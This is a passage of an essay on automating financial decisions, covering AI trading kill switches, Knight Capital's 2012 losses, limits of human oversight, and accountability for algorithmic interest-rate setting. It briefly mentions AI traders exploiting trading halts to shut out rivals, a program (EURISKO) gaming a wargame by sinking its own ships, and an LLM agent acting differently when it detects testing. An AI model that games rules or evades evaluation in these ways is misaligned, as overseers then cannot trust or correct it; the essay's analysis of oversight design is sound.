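Brunnermeier worries that AI traders could exploit a halt as they would any other predictable rule. They might strengthen the magnet effect, trigger a halt to shut out rivals, or take positions that profit from the auction that restarts trading. Randomly changing the threshold would make this harder but would also leave other investors less sure when they could sell. Wide gaps between thresholds seem safer, since they make it more expensive to push the market from one to the next.

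### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and its staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new software reused a setting that had once activated this function, so when customers' orders arrived, the eighth server kept sending out orders for them even after they had been filled.

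The program made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight's system had sent 97 internal emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but staff did not act on them. Once trading began, they could see that something was wrong but not what. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

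In the terms of the off-switch game, Knight's staff could intervene but lacked the information to do it well. They could have stopped all orders without diagnosing the fault, though this would have interrupted customers' trades. Instead they tried to repair the system while it was trading. An emergency procedure should begin with a simple stop and leave repairs until afterwards.

An automatic limit would have stopped the orders faster than any of the staff could. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to a control that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning them. At the average pace of those trades, the account would have reached its limit in about a second.

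### What people can and cannot oversee

Supervisors no longer assume that a person can check every step. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) says that relying on a human in the loop for all AI agents' actions is "unlikely to be realistic". If an agent makes 10,000 trades a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each, checking them all takes 83 hours of work per day. Checking only the largest 1 percent takes 50 minutes, but then a flaw that appears in thousands of small trades gets through, as it did at Knight.

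Brunnermeier describes the same trade-off in choosing the size above which a trade needs human approval. If the threshold is too high, the agent acts unchecked when it matters most. If it is too low, people gradually come to approve everything, and the authorities can then blame whoever approved a trade even though nobody was controlling the agent.

Understanding the algorithms is an even harder problem than workload. On the Atlanta Fed's panel about AI in markets, the economist Thierry Foucault described experiments in which simple algorithms learned to set the price of an asset. He and his colleagues could easily describe what the algorithms did at each step, but found it very difficult to predict or explain the eventual outcome. A person asked to approve one of the algorithms' prices would have had little basis for a decision.

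People can sometimes stop a decision without understanding it. Knight Capital's staff didn't need to know why a program was buying shares, only that it had bought billions of dollars' worth that the firm didn't want. An override based on results works when harm appears early and is easy to recognize, but it works badly for monetary policy, where the effects of a sensible interest rate and a disastrous one may look alike for a year.

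People also lose skills they rarely use. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation tends to leave operators with the hardest tasks and less practice at them. Brunnermeier compares this to satellite navigation, which has left people worse at finding their way and made paper maps harder to buy. If software set interest rates for ten years, many officials with the power to take over would never have set one.

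Finally, the shutdown itself may do damage. If a kill switch stops a market maker after it has bought $50 million of shares but before it has sold futures as protection, a 4 percent fall in the shares costs it $2 million. Its broker may then demand more collateral, which forces it to sell. Brunnermeier expects such effects to spread, because algorithms supply most of the orders that other traders rely on. If they supply 80 percent of the buy orders and the switch removes them all, a sale of the same size goes roughly five times as far down the list of remaining buyers.

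Brunnermeier calls the kill switch an illusion once society depends on AI trading, because human traders could not replace the algorithms overnight, just as cash could not suddenly replace electronic payments. This is a good argument against shutting down all of a market's algorithms at once. It applies much less to a single firm, whose competitors can take over, or to a central bank that still has officials who can set an interest rate.

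The danger in markets is also still mostly in the future. Breeden says trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. She asks whether markets will need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models. The Bank of England is working with the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bundesbank on experimental simulations of how AI agents might herd. These simulations could also test such safeguards before a crisis.

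### Making an override usable

Brunnermeier proposes dividing the market to provide the missing fallback. One venue would handle fast trading dominated by AI, and another would handle slower, simpler orders. If the authorities had to switch off the first, essential trading could move to the second. People would also keep their skills by trading there every day.

A separate, slower venue makes a kill switch more credible, but it splits buyers and sellers between two markets even when nothing is wrong. Brunnermeier accepts that loss in order to stop a cascade. A bigger weakness is that a venue that normally handled 5 percent of trading would struggle to absorb the rest in a panic. It could keep working when AI traders fail, but it could not isolate investors from a crash in the other market, because anyone able to trade in both would buy in the cheaper one and so link the two prices.

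For other systems, the fallback may be a second institution. Breeden asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions after a cyberattack, as banks can under Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022. Brunnermeier wants stress tests in which a widely used AI model fails or its supplier withdraws it, to see whether banks could switch to a rival model or an older version. Similarly, a central bank could have its staff prepare their own interest-rate decision before looking at the software's.

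Hard limits on how far an algorithm can move a policy instrument reduce the oversight it needs. Suppose software can change the interest rate by no more than a quarter of a percentage point per month without a vote. If a data error makes the formula prescribe a rate eight points too low, the actual rate will be at most a quarter of a point off after the first month. Officials will have weeks to find the mistake, and they don't need to understand the program to ask why it keeps making the largest change allowed.

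The same limit would have been harmful in March 2020, when the Fed cut its rate by one and a half points within two weeks. Officials would have had to approve the larger cut, and a slow or divided committee might not have done so in time. Still, it makes sense for the software to handle small, routine changes and for people to decide on the rare large ones, where their knowledge of unusual events is most useful.

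Slowing an automated system down is often the simplest remedy. A change in the interest rate takes a year or more to have its main effect on inflation, so waiting two days for a committee to check it does little harm. Speed matters more in share trading, but much of the advantage comes from being faster than other traders. Trading shares in auctions every second or every few minutes, instead of continuously, would give supervisors more time to react while still letting investors trade. In a currency run, though, delay can be harmful, as it was when DAI's auctions ended before its owners could vote.

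People also have to rehearse trading halts. US exchanges and data providers test the market-wide halts four times a year. While preparing for a 2019 test of how to reopen after a 20 percent fall, they discovered that the main exchanges planned to reopen in different ways. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the first halts in over two decades. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one test a year and confirm that they could receive the halt messages and send orders afterwards.

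Such a test shows that the equipment works and that people know their part, but not that they would make good decisions in a panic. The Bank of England has come closer to testing this with exercises in which firms respond over several rounds as they learn what others have done. A rehearsal for an automated central bank would have to include a case in which the software is right but looks wrong, because officials also need practice in leaving it alone.

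### Matching the override to the loop

The right form of override depends first on how quickly a bad action does serious harm.

| What the software controls | Time until serious harm | Suitable override |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's trading orders | Seconds | Automatic limits outside the program, with people deciding when to restart |
| Trading across a market | Minutes | Preset halts with widely spaced thresholds |
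| A currency peg or stablecoin | Hours to days | Officials on duty who can slow or pause the mechanism under published conditions |
| A policy interest rate | Months | Human approval before each change, or a veto within a few days |
| The policy rule itself | Years | A slow public process, with a costly escape clause for emergencies |

In the fastest automated systems, people can only act beforehand, by setting limits, and afterwards, by deciding whether to restart. The 2010 pause in E-mini futures trading lasted five seconds, too short for a committee to discuss anything. With a currency peg, there is time for human judgment, but it has to come early. Terra's operators halted its blockchain only after LUNA had lost nearly all its value. Hong Kong's officials intervened in 1998 while their reserves were still ample, by buying shares, which no rule had provided for.

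Restarting a trading program should be harder than stopping it. If one person can stop the program but two must agree to restart it, a false alarm loses the firm some business, and a failure that nobody caught in time does not lead straight to a second one. This works because a firm can usually stay out of the market for an hour without serious harm. It would work badly for a currency peg, where one nervous official could start a run by pausing it.

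For an interest rate, the more important decision is how to set it once the software is switched off. Freezing the rate may be sensible for a month but harmful if it lasts a year. A central bank could instead name a simple published formula as the fallback and set a date by which its committee must either choose a rate itself or turn the software back on.

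## Who sets the objective and who answers for the result

Any fallback formula, like the program it replaces, depends on someone's judgment of how much output to give up for lower inflation. A committee can revisit that judgment at every meeting, but if software sets the interest rate, the people who write its objective have to make it in advance, for situations they haven't seen.

### Choosing the weight

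Suppose a jump in oil prices leaves a central bank with two options. It can let inflation run 2 points above target and keep output at its sustainable level, or it can bring inflation back to target by pushing output 3 percent below that level. If the loss function squares each deviation and gives output a weight of λ, the loss is 4 for the first option and 9λ for the second, so the second is better whenever λ is below 4/9. By a common rule of thumb, an output gap of −3 percent adds about 1.5 points to unemployment, or roughly 2.5 million people in the United States. A program minimizing this loss would cause those job losses with λ at 0.4 but not at 0.5. Economic data cannot show which value is right, because the choice depends on how much people mind unemployment compared with inflation.

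A central bank can also choose something in between. If each percent of lost output lowers inflation by two thirds of a point, the output gap that minimizes the loss is −12/(4 + 9λ).

| λ | Best output gap | Inflation above target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.4% | 0.4 points |
| 0.25 | −1.9% | 0.7 points |
| 4/9 | −1.5% | 1.0 points |
| 1 | −0.9% | 1.4 points |

Committee members with weights of 0.25 and 1 would both vote for a first rate increase, and could put off arguing about how far to raise rates. The FOMC often works this way. It voted unanimously to raise its rate in September 2026, but Reuters' *Fed policymakers divided over rate-hike logic in September, minutes show* (2026) describes several reasons for the votes. Many members wanted insurance against persistent inflation, others wanted to stop energy costs from spreading to other prices, and a couple thought the neutral rate had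 risen. In October two members dissented because they wanted another increase (Chinn, *The Taylor Rule and Today’s Dissents*, 2026).

Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but not how to weigh these goals against each other. Warsh denies that the first two conflict. He is roughly right when demand falls, since a rate cut then helps both employment and inflation. A San Francisco Fed working paper, *A Dual Mandate Can Support Price Stability* (2026), finds that an employment goal can even make inflation steadier after such shocks. Employment changes slowly, so a central bank that cares about it responds to a slump for longer, much as if it had promised to make up for past misses of its inflation target. But the paper finds that this similarity no longer holds after supply shocks, such as the jump in oil prices described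 above.

The implicit weight the Fed gives employment relative to price stability can change without any change in the law. *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh isn't as focused on employment* (Wong and Woods, 2026) reports that Warsh seems to be moving away from treating the two goals as equal. The FOMC's June statement added the sentence "The Committee will deliver price stability" (quoted in *A Regime Decision, Not a Rate Decision*, 2026). *The Fed Chair Picked a Side. The Committee Should Write It Down* (Harker, 2026) argues that the Fed has chosen to favor price stability when its goals conflict, and that it should put this priority in writing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Dual mandate, dual headache* calls on Congress to make price stability the only goal.

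Harker's proposal would make the Fed easier to judge, but a programmer would still need a value for λ. Taken literally, "price stability first" means λ = 0, and the central bank accepts the full 3 percent loss of output. The phrase could also mean any λ below 4/9, which allows an output loss from 1.5 to 3 percent. Even with a single goal, someone must decide how quickly inflation should return to target, and a faster return usually means more job losses. Congress has the best claim to make this choice, since it is mostly about values. If an automated central bank published its λ, voters could at least see the trade-off chosen for them.

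Some objectives are hard to write down in advance. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) notes that a typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43. Before a crisis, officials can state their goal only in broad terms, such as preventing the failure of important banks. During one, political leaders usually take charge, because only they have the legitimacy to change laws or shift large losses from one group to another. This is a strong argument against automating bank rescues and a weaker one against automating routine interest-rate decisions.

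Danielsson and Uthemann also recall EURISKO, a program that won a naval wargame in the 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships. The organizers changed the rules after each of its victories and eventually told its creator to stay away. A central bank could likewise correct its program's objective after each surprise, but by then the economy would already have suffered the consequences.

### Holding a program to account

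In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics argues for keeping people in charge. Before we appoint officials, Danielsson writes, we can ask how they would act in hypothetical situations and make them justify their answers. Afterwards, legislators can call them to testify, and officials who do badly can lose their jobs, their reputations or even their freedom. Danielsson says an AI "will not care" if we try to hold it to account.

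Officials often refuse to answer hypothetical questions. *Warsh's Forward Guidance Paradox* (EconReporter, 2026) reports that at his confirmation hearing in April 2026, Warsh told senators he did not think he should say in advance what he might decide. Other clues to a candidate's behaviour can mislead. In March, Hetzel quoted a Wall Street economist who said markets were convinced that Warsh would push for aggressive rate cuts whatever the data showed. Within four months of taking office, Warsh had led the Fed to raise its rate.

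A program is much easier to question, because its owners can run it through 10,000 simulated recessions overnight and publish every decision. In an earlier VoxEU column, Danielsson and co-authors concede that one can observe an AI's decisions in hypothetical cases, but object that it is hard to get an explanation for them. The tests also cover only situations somebody thought of, and an LLM agent might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

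A committee explains its decisions after making them, and its explanations can be vague. The minutes of the Fed's September meeting appeared three weeks later, and the full transcript will stay secret for five years. Hetzel wants the Fed to release transcripts after about three months and to follow a stated rule, because he thinks a chairman who uses the language of discretion can blame any instability on some outside factor. Employ America, a research and advocacy group, complained in the summer that Warsh had promised price stability without explaining how the Fed would deliver it.

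Code has an advantage over a committee here because auditors can replay it. Nobody can rerun the FOMC's meeting of August 1970 with a better estimate of potential output, but auditors can give a formula the same data, check that it produces the same interest rate, and then change one input at a time to see which mattered. They can do the same with a trained network if the central bank has kept the exact model and the data as they stood that day. An LLM agent is harder to replay because its answers can vary at random. Unless the central bank has also recorded the random numbers, an agent that repeats each decision in 95 percent of reruns has only about a 66 percent chance of reproducing all eight of a year's decisions.

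Replaying a program's decision shows what it did and what it would have done under other conditions, but doesn't justify the decision. A language model can write a justification on request, but that text may not describe the process that produced the decision. People rationalize too, though legislators can question an official about an inconsistency and remember the answer at the next hearing.

Danielsson is right that a formula can't be punished by dismissal. But dismissal matters partly because people may be lazy, corrupt or worried about their careers, and a formula is none of these. If it performs badly, its owners can replace it. The people who chose it do have careers to worry about, and the institution that deploys it remains answerable for the result. A Fed chair could testify about a program's decisions just as chairs now testify about decisions based on staff forecasts.

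Responsibility could be spread so widely that nobody bears it. Officials could blame the developers, who could blame the data or the objective they were given. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that limiting AI to advice would prevent this, since an official who had come to depend on the advice could say little more at a hearing than that the program had recommended the decision. A sensible precaution would be to name one official who answers for the objective and another who approves each new version of the program, and to have both testify before a major change.

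Danielsson and Uthemann also ask how a bank could challenge a decision by a regulator's AI if neither the regulator nor a judge can understand it. This is a serious problem for supervision because a decision may put a particular bank out of business. An interest rate applies to everybody, and borrowers already have no right to appeal it, so automating it would not take that right away. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) frames the general question well, asking under what institutional conditions delegation stays safe and auditable rather than whether to use AI at all.

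Central bankers are also less answerable than Danielsson's list suggests, by design. A president can remove a Fed governor only "for cause", a phrase generally understood to exclude disagreements over interest rates. A president who could easily fire officials for bad policy could also fire them for good but unpopular policy.

### Pressure from a president

The main political argument for automation is that a president can threaten or flatter a central banker before an election, but not a program, which has no job to lose and no ambitions. Recent events have made this argument more persuasive. In August 2025 President Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates, became the first president to try to fire a Fed governor. He cited allegations of mortgage fraud against Lisa Cook, which she denied. Cook called the allegations a pretext and said she had "refused to bow to political pressure",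 according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*.

The Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 on 29 June 2026 to let Cook stay in office while the case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* explains that the majority thought that courts could review such a removal and that Cook had not received the required notice and chance of a hearing. On the same day, the Court allowed presidents to fire the heads of other independent agencies at will (Fortune, 2026). But the Court did not define what would count as cause at the Fed, Semafor noted, and by August the administration was trying again to remove Cook, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026).

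Even so, the committee has shown that people can resist political pressure. On 16 September 2026, less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, it raised its rate by a quarter point to between 3.75 and 4 percent. Wolfers (2026), in *A Tale of Three Kevins*, stresses that this was the first increase since 2023 and directly contrary to what Trump had demanded of Warsh, the chairman he had chosen. *A Regime Decision, Not a Rate Decision* had already withdrawn its author's doubts about whether Warsh would stand up to the White House.

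One increase doesn't show that pressure never works. The Fed cut its rate three times in 2025, and nobody outside can tell how much the president's demands contributed, because the labour market was also a reason to cut. The decision not to raise the rate again on 28 October, six days before the elections, is equally hard to interpret. Chinn pointed to calculations showing that the rate was too low under the Taylor rule, but Reuters had reported weaker data on jobs and inflation earlier in the month. Officials under pressure might also raise the rate too far in order to prove their independence. With a published formula, outsiders could check whether the data explained a decision, which would protect honest officials from suspicion and expose dishonest ones.

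But a president could still influence the program by putting pressure on whoever maintains it. If the FOMC could edit the formula by majority vote, the program would be only as independent as the FOMC, which a president can legally influence through appointments. The Senate Banking Committee advanced Warsh's nomination by 13 votes to 11 along party lines (Roytburg, 2026, *Former Fed economist raises alarm on Warsh after historically partisan vote*). New appointees could lower the assumed neutral rate in the Taylor rule from 2 percent to 1, which would make every later interest rate a full point lower. A president who wants lower rates from a committee has to win the argument at eight meetings a year, whereas a single edit to the program would keep rates lower until somebody reversed it.

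Political pressure can also target the data. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Even if nobody has falsified the figures since, the firing points to a risk for an automated central bank. If a statistics agency understated inflation by one point, a program following the Taylor rule would set the interest rate 1.5 points too low, while a committee that doubted the figures could look at other evidence.

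Automation helps protect economic policy from political interference only if the formula, its weights and its data have at least as much legal protection as Federal Reserve governors have now. Requiring Congress to approve changes would make a sudden edit before an election difficult, but the law would still need an escape clause for emergencies.

### Bills to require a policy rule

House Republicans tried several times between 2014 and 2017 to make the Fed publish a rule and explain any departures from it. The most detailed attempt to get its own vote was the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act of 2015, or FORM Act. *H.R. 3189, the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization FORM Act of 2015*, a summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Huizenga, describes a policy rule as an equation that shows why the Fed recommends a course and lets the public predict how it will change.

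*H.R. 3189* (2015), a U.S. House bill, gave the Fed chair 48 hours after each FOMC meeting to send Congress and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, a "Directive Policy Rule" and the names of the members who had voted for it. The rule had to state which interest rate it controlled, what data it used, and the coefficients that produced the current setting. It also had to give a range of future settings if the data changed, and calculate expected inflation over five years "with mathematical precision".

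The FOMC could design its own rule but had to compare it with a reference rule, which was Taylor's 1993 formula with the same constants. If the two differed, the Fed had to explain by how much, justify the difference in detail, and say when it might amend its rule. The Fed could depart from its own rule if it decided that "changing market conditions" made following it impossible or unwise. It then had 48 hours to submit an explanation and an updated rule, and the GAO had another 48 hours to check whether they complied with the act. If they did not, the chair of either congressional committee responsible for the Fed could summon the Fed's chair to testify, and the committee could request a GAO audit of monetary policy.

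This procedure amounted to a rule with an escape clause, so it did not hand the interest rate to a formula. To use the clause, the Fed would have had to file paperwork, testify and possibly undergo an audit. The bill also required the Fed to state the rule's coefficients but not λ, the weight it places on output. The same coefficients can reflect different weights depending on how one thinks the economy works, so the Fed could have complied without revealing how many jobs it would give up to lower inflation by a point.

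Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, asked House leaders to reject the bill, mainly because it would let Congress and the GAO second-guess interest-rate decisions as the Fed made them (Yellen 2015). Since the late 1970s, Congress had set long-run goals and left the Fed to decide how to pursue them. Yellen added that economists did not agree on any single rule, and that even in the calm 1980s and 1990s the Fed had often departed from the reference rule, mostly by keeping policy tighter. She also argued that no simple rule dealt adequately with the floor on interest rates. She cited a study by Fed economists which suggested that if the Fed had followed the reference rule after the financial crisis and announced that it would continue to do so, unemployment would still have been above 6 percent in late 2015, compared with an actual rate of about 5 percent, and inflation would have been somewhat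 below zero.

The study is a reason not to follow the Taylor rule blindly, but the bill did not require blind adherence. The FOMC could have written a rule that allowed for the floor on interest rates, or cited changing market conditions to depart from its rule. Yellen's objection about political pressure is much harder to answer. A committee chairman who wanted lower rates could have called a hearing every time the Fed changed its rule, and the Fed might have kept a bad rule to avoid one. The bill's supporters could reply that an institution with so much power should expect such questions. But the Fed already testified to Congress regularly, and outside accountants audited its financial statements every year, as Yellen pointed out.

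The House passed the FORM Act on 19 November 2015. Its sponsor and all 20 cosponsors were Republicans, and the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2015) strongly opposed it. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee in December, and it advanced no further, according to LegiScan's *FORM Act of 2015* (2015). A milder Senate bill would have required the Fed to compare its decisions with a rule and report the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve: Legislation in the 114th Congress*, only the House versions would have triggered audits and testimony when the Fed departed from the rule. In 2017 the House passed similar requirements in a larger banking bill, the Financial CHOICE Act, and the Senate again did not take them up.

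The Fed has since published the prescriptions of several rules in its regular reports to Congress, but no law requires it to choose a rule or explain its departures from one. At Jackson Hole, Warsh promised "more robust rules to guide policy decisions" but declined to commit to a Taylor rule, saying that economists' knowledge "just doesn't extend that far".
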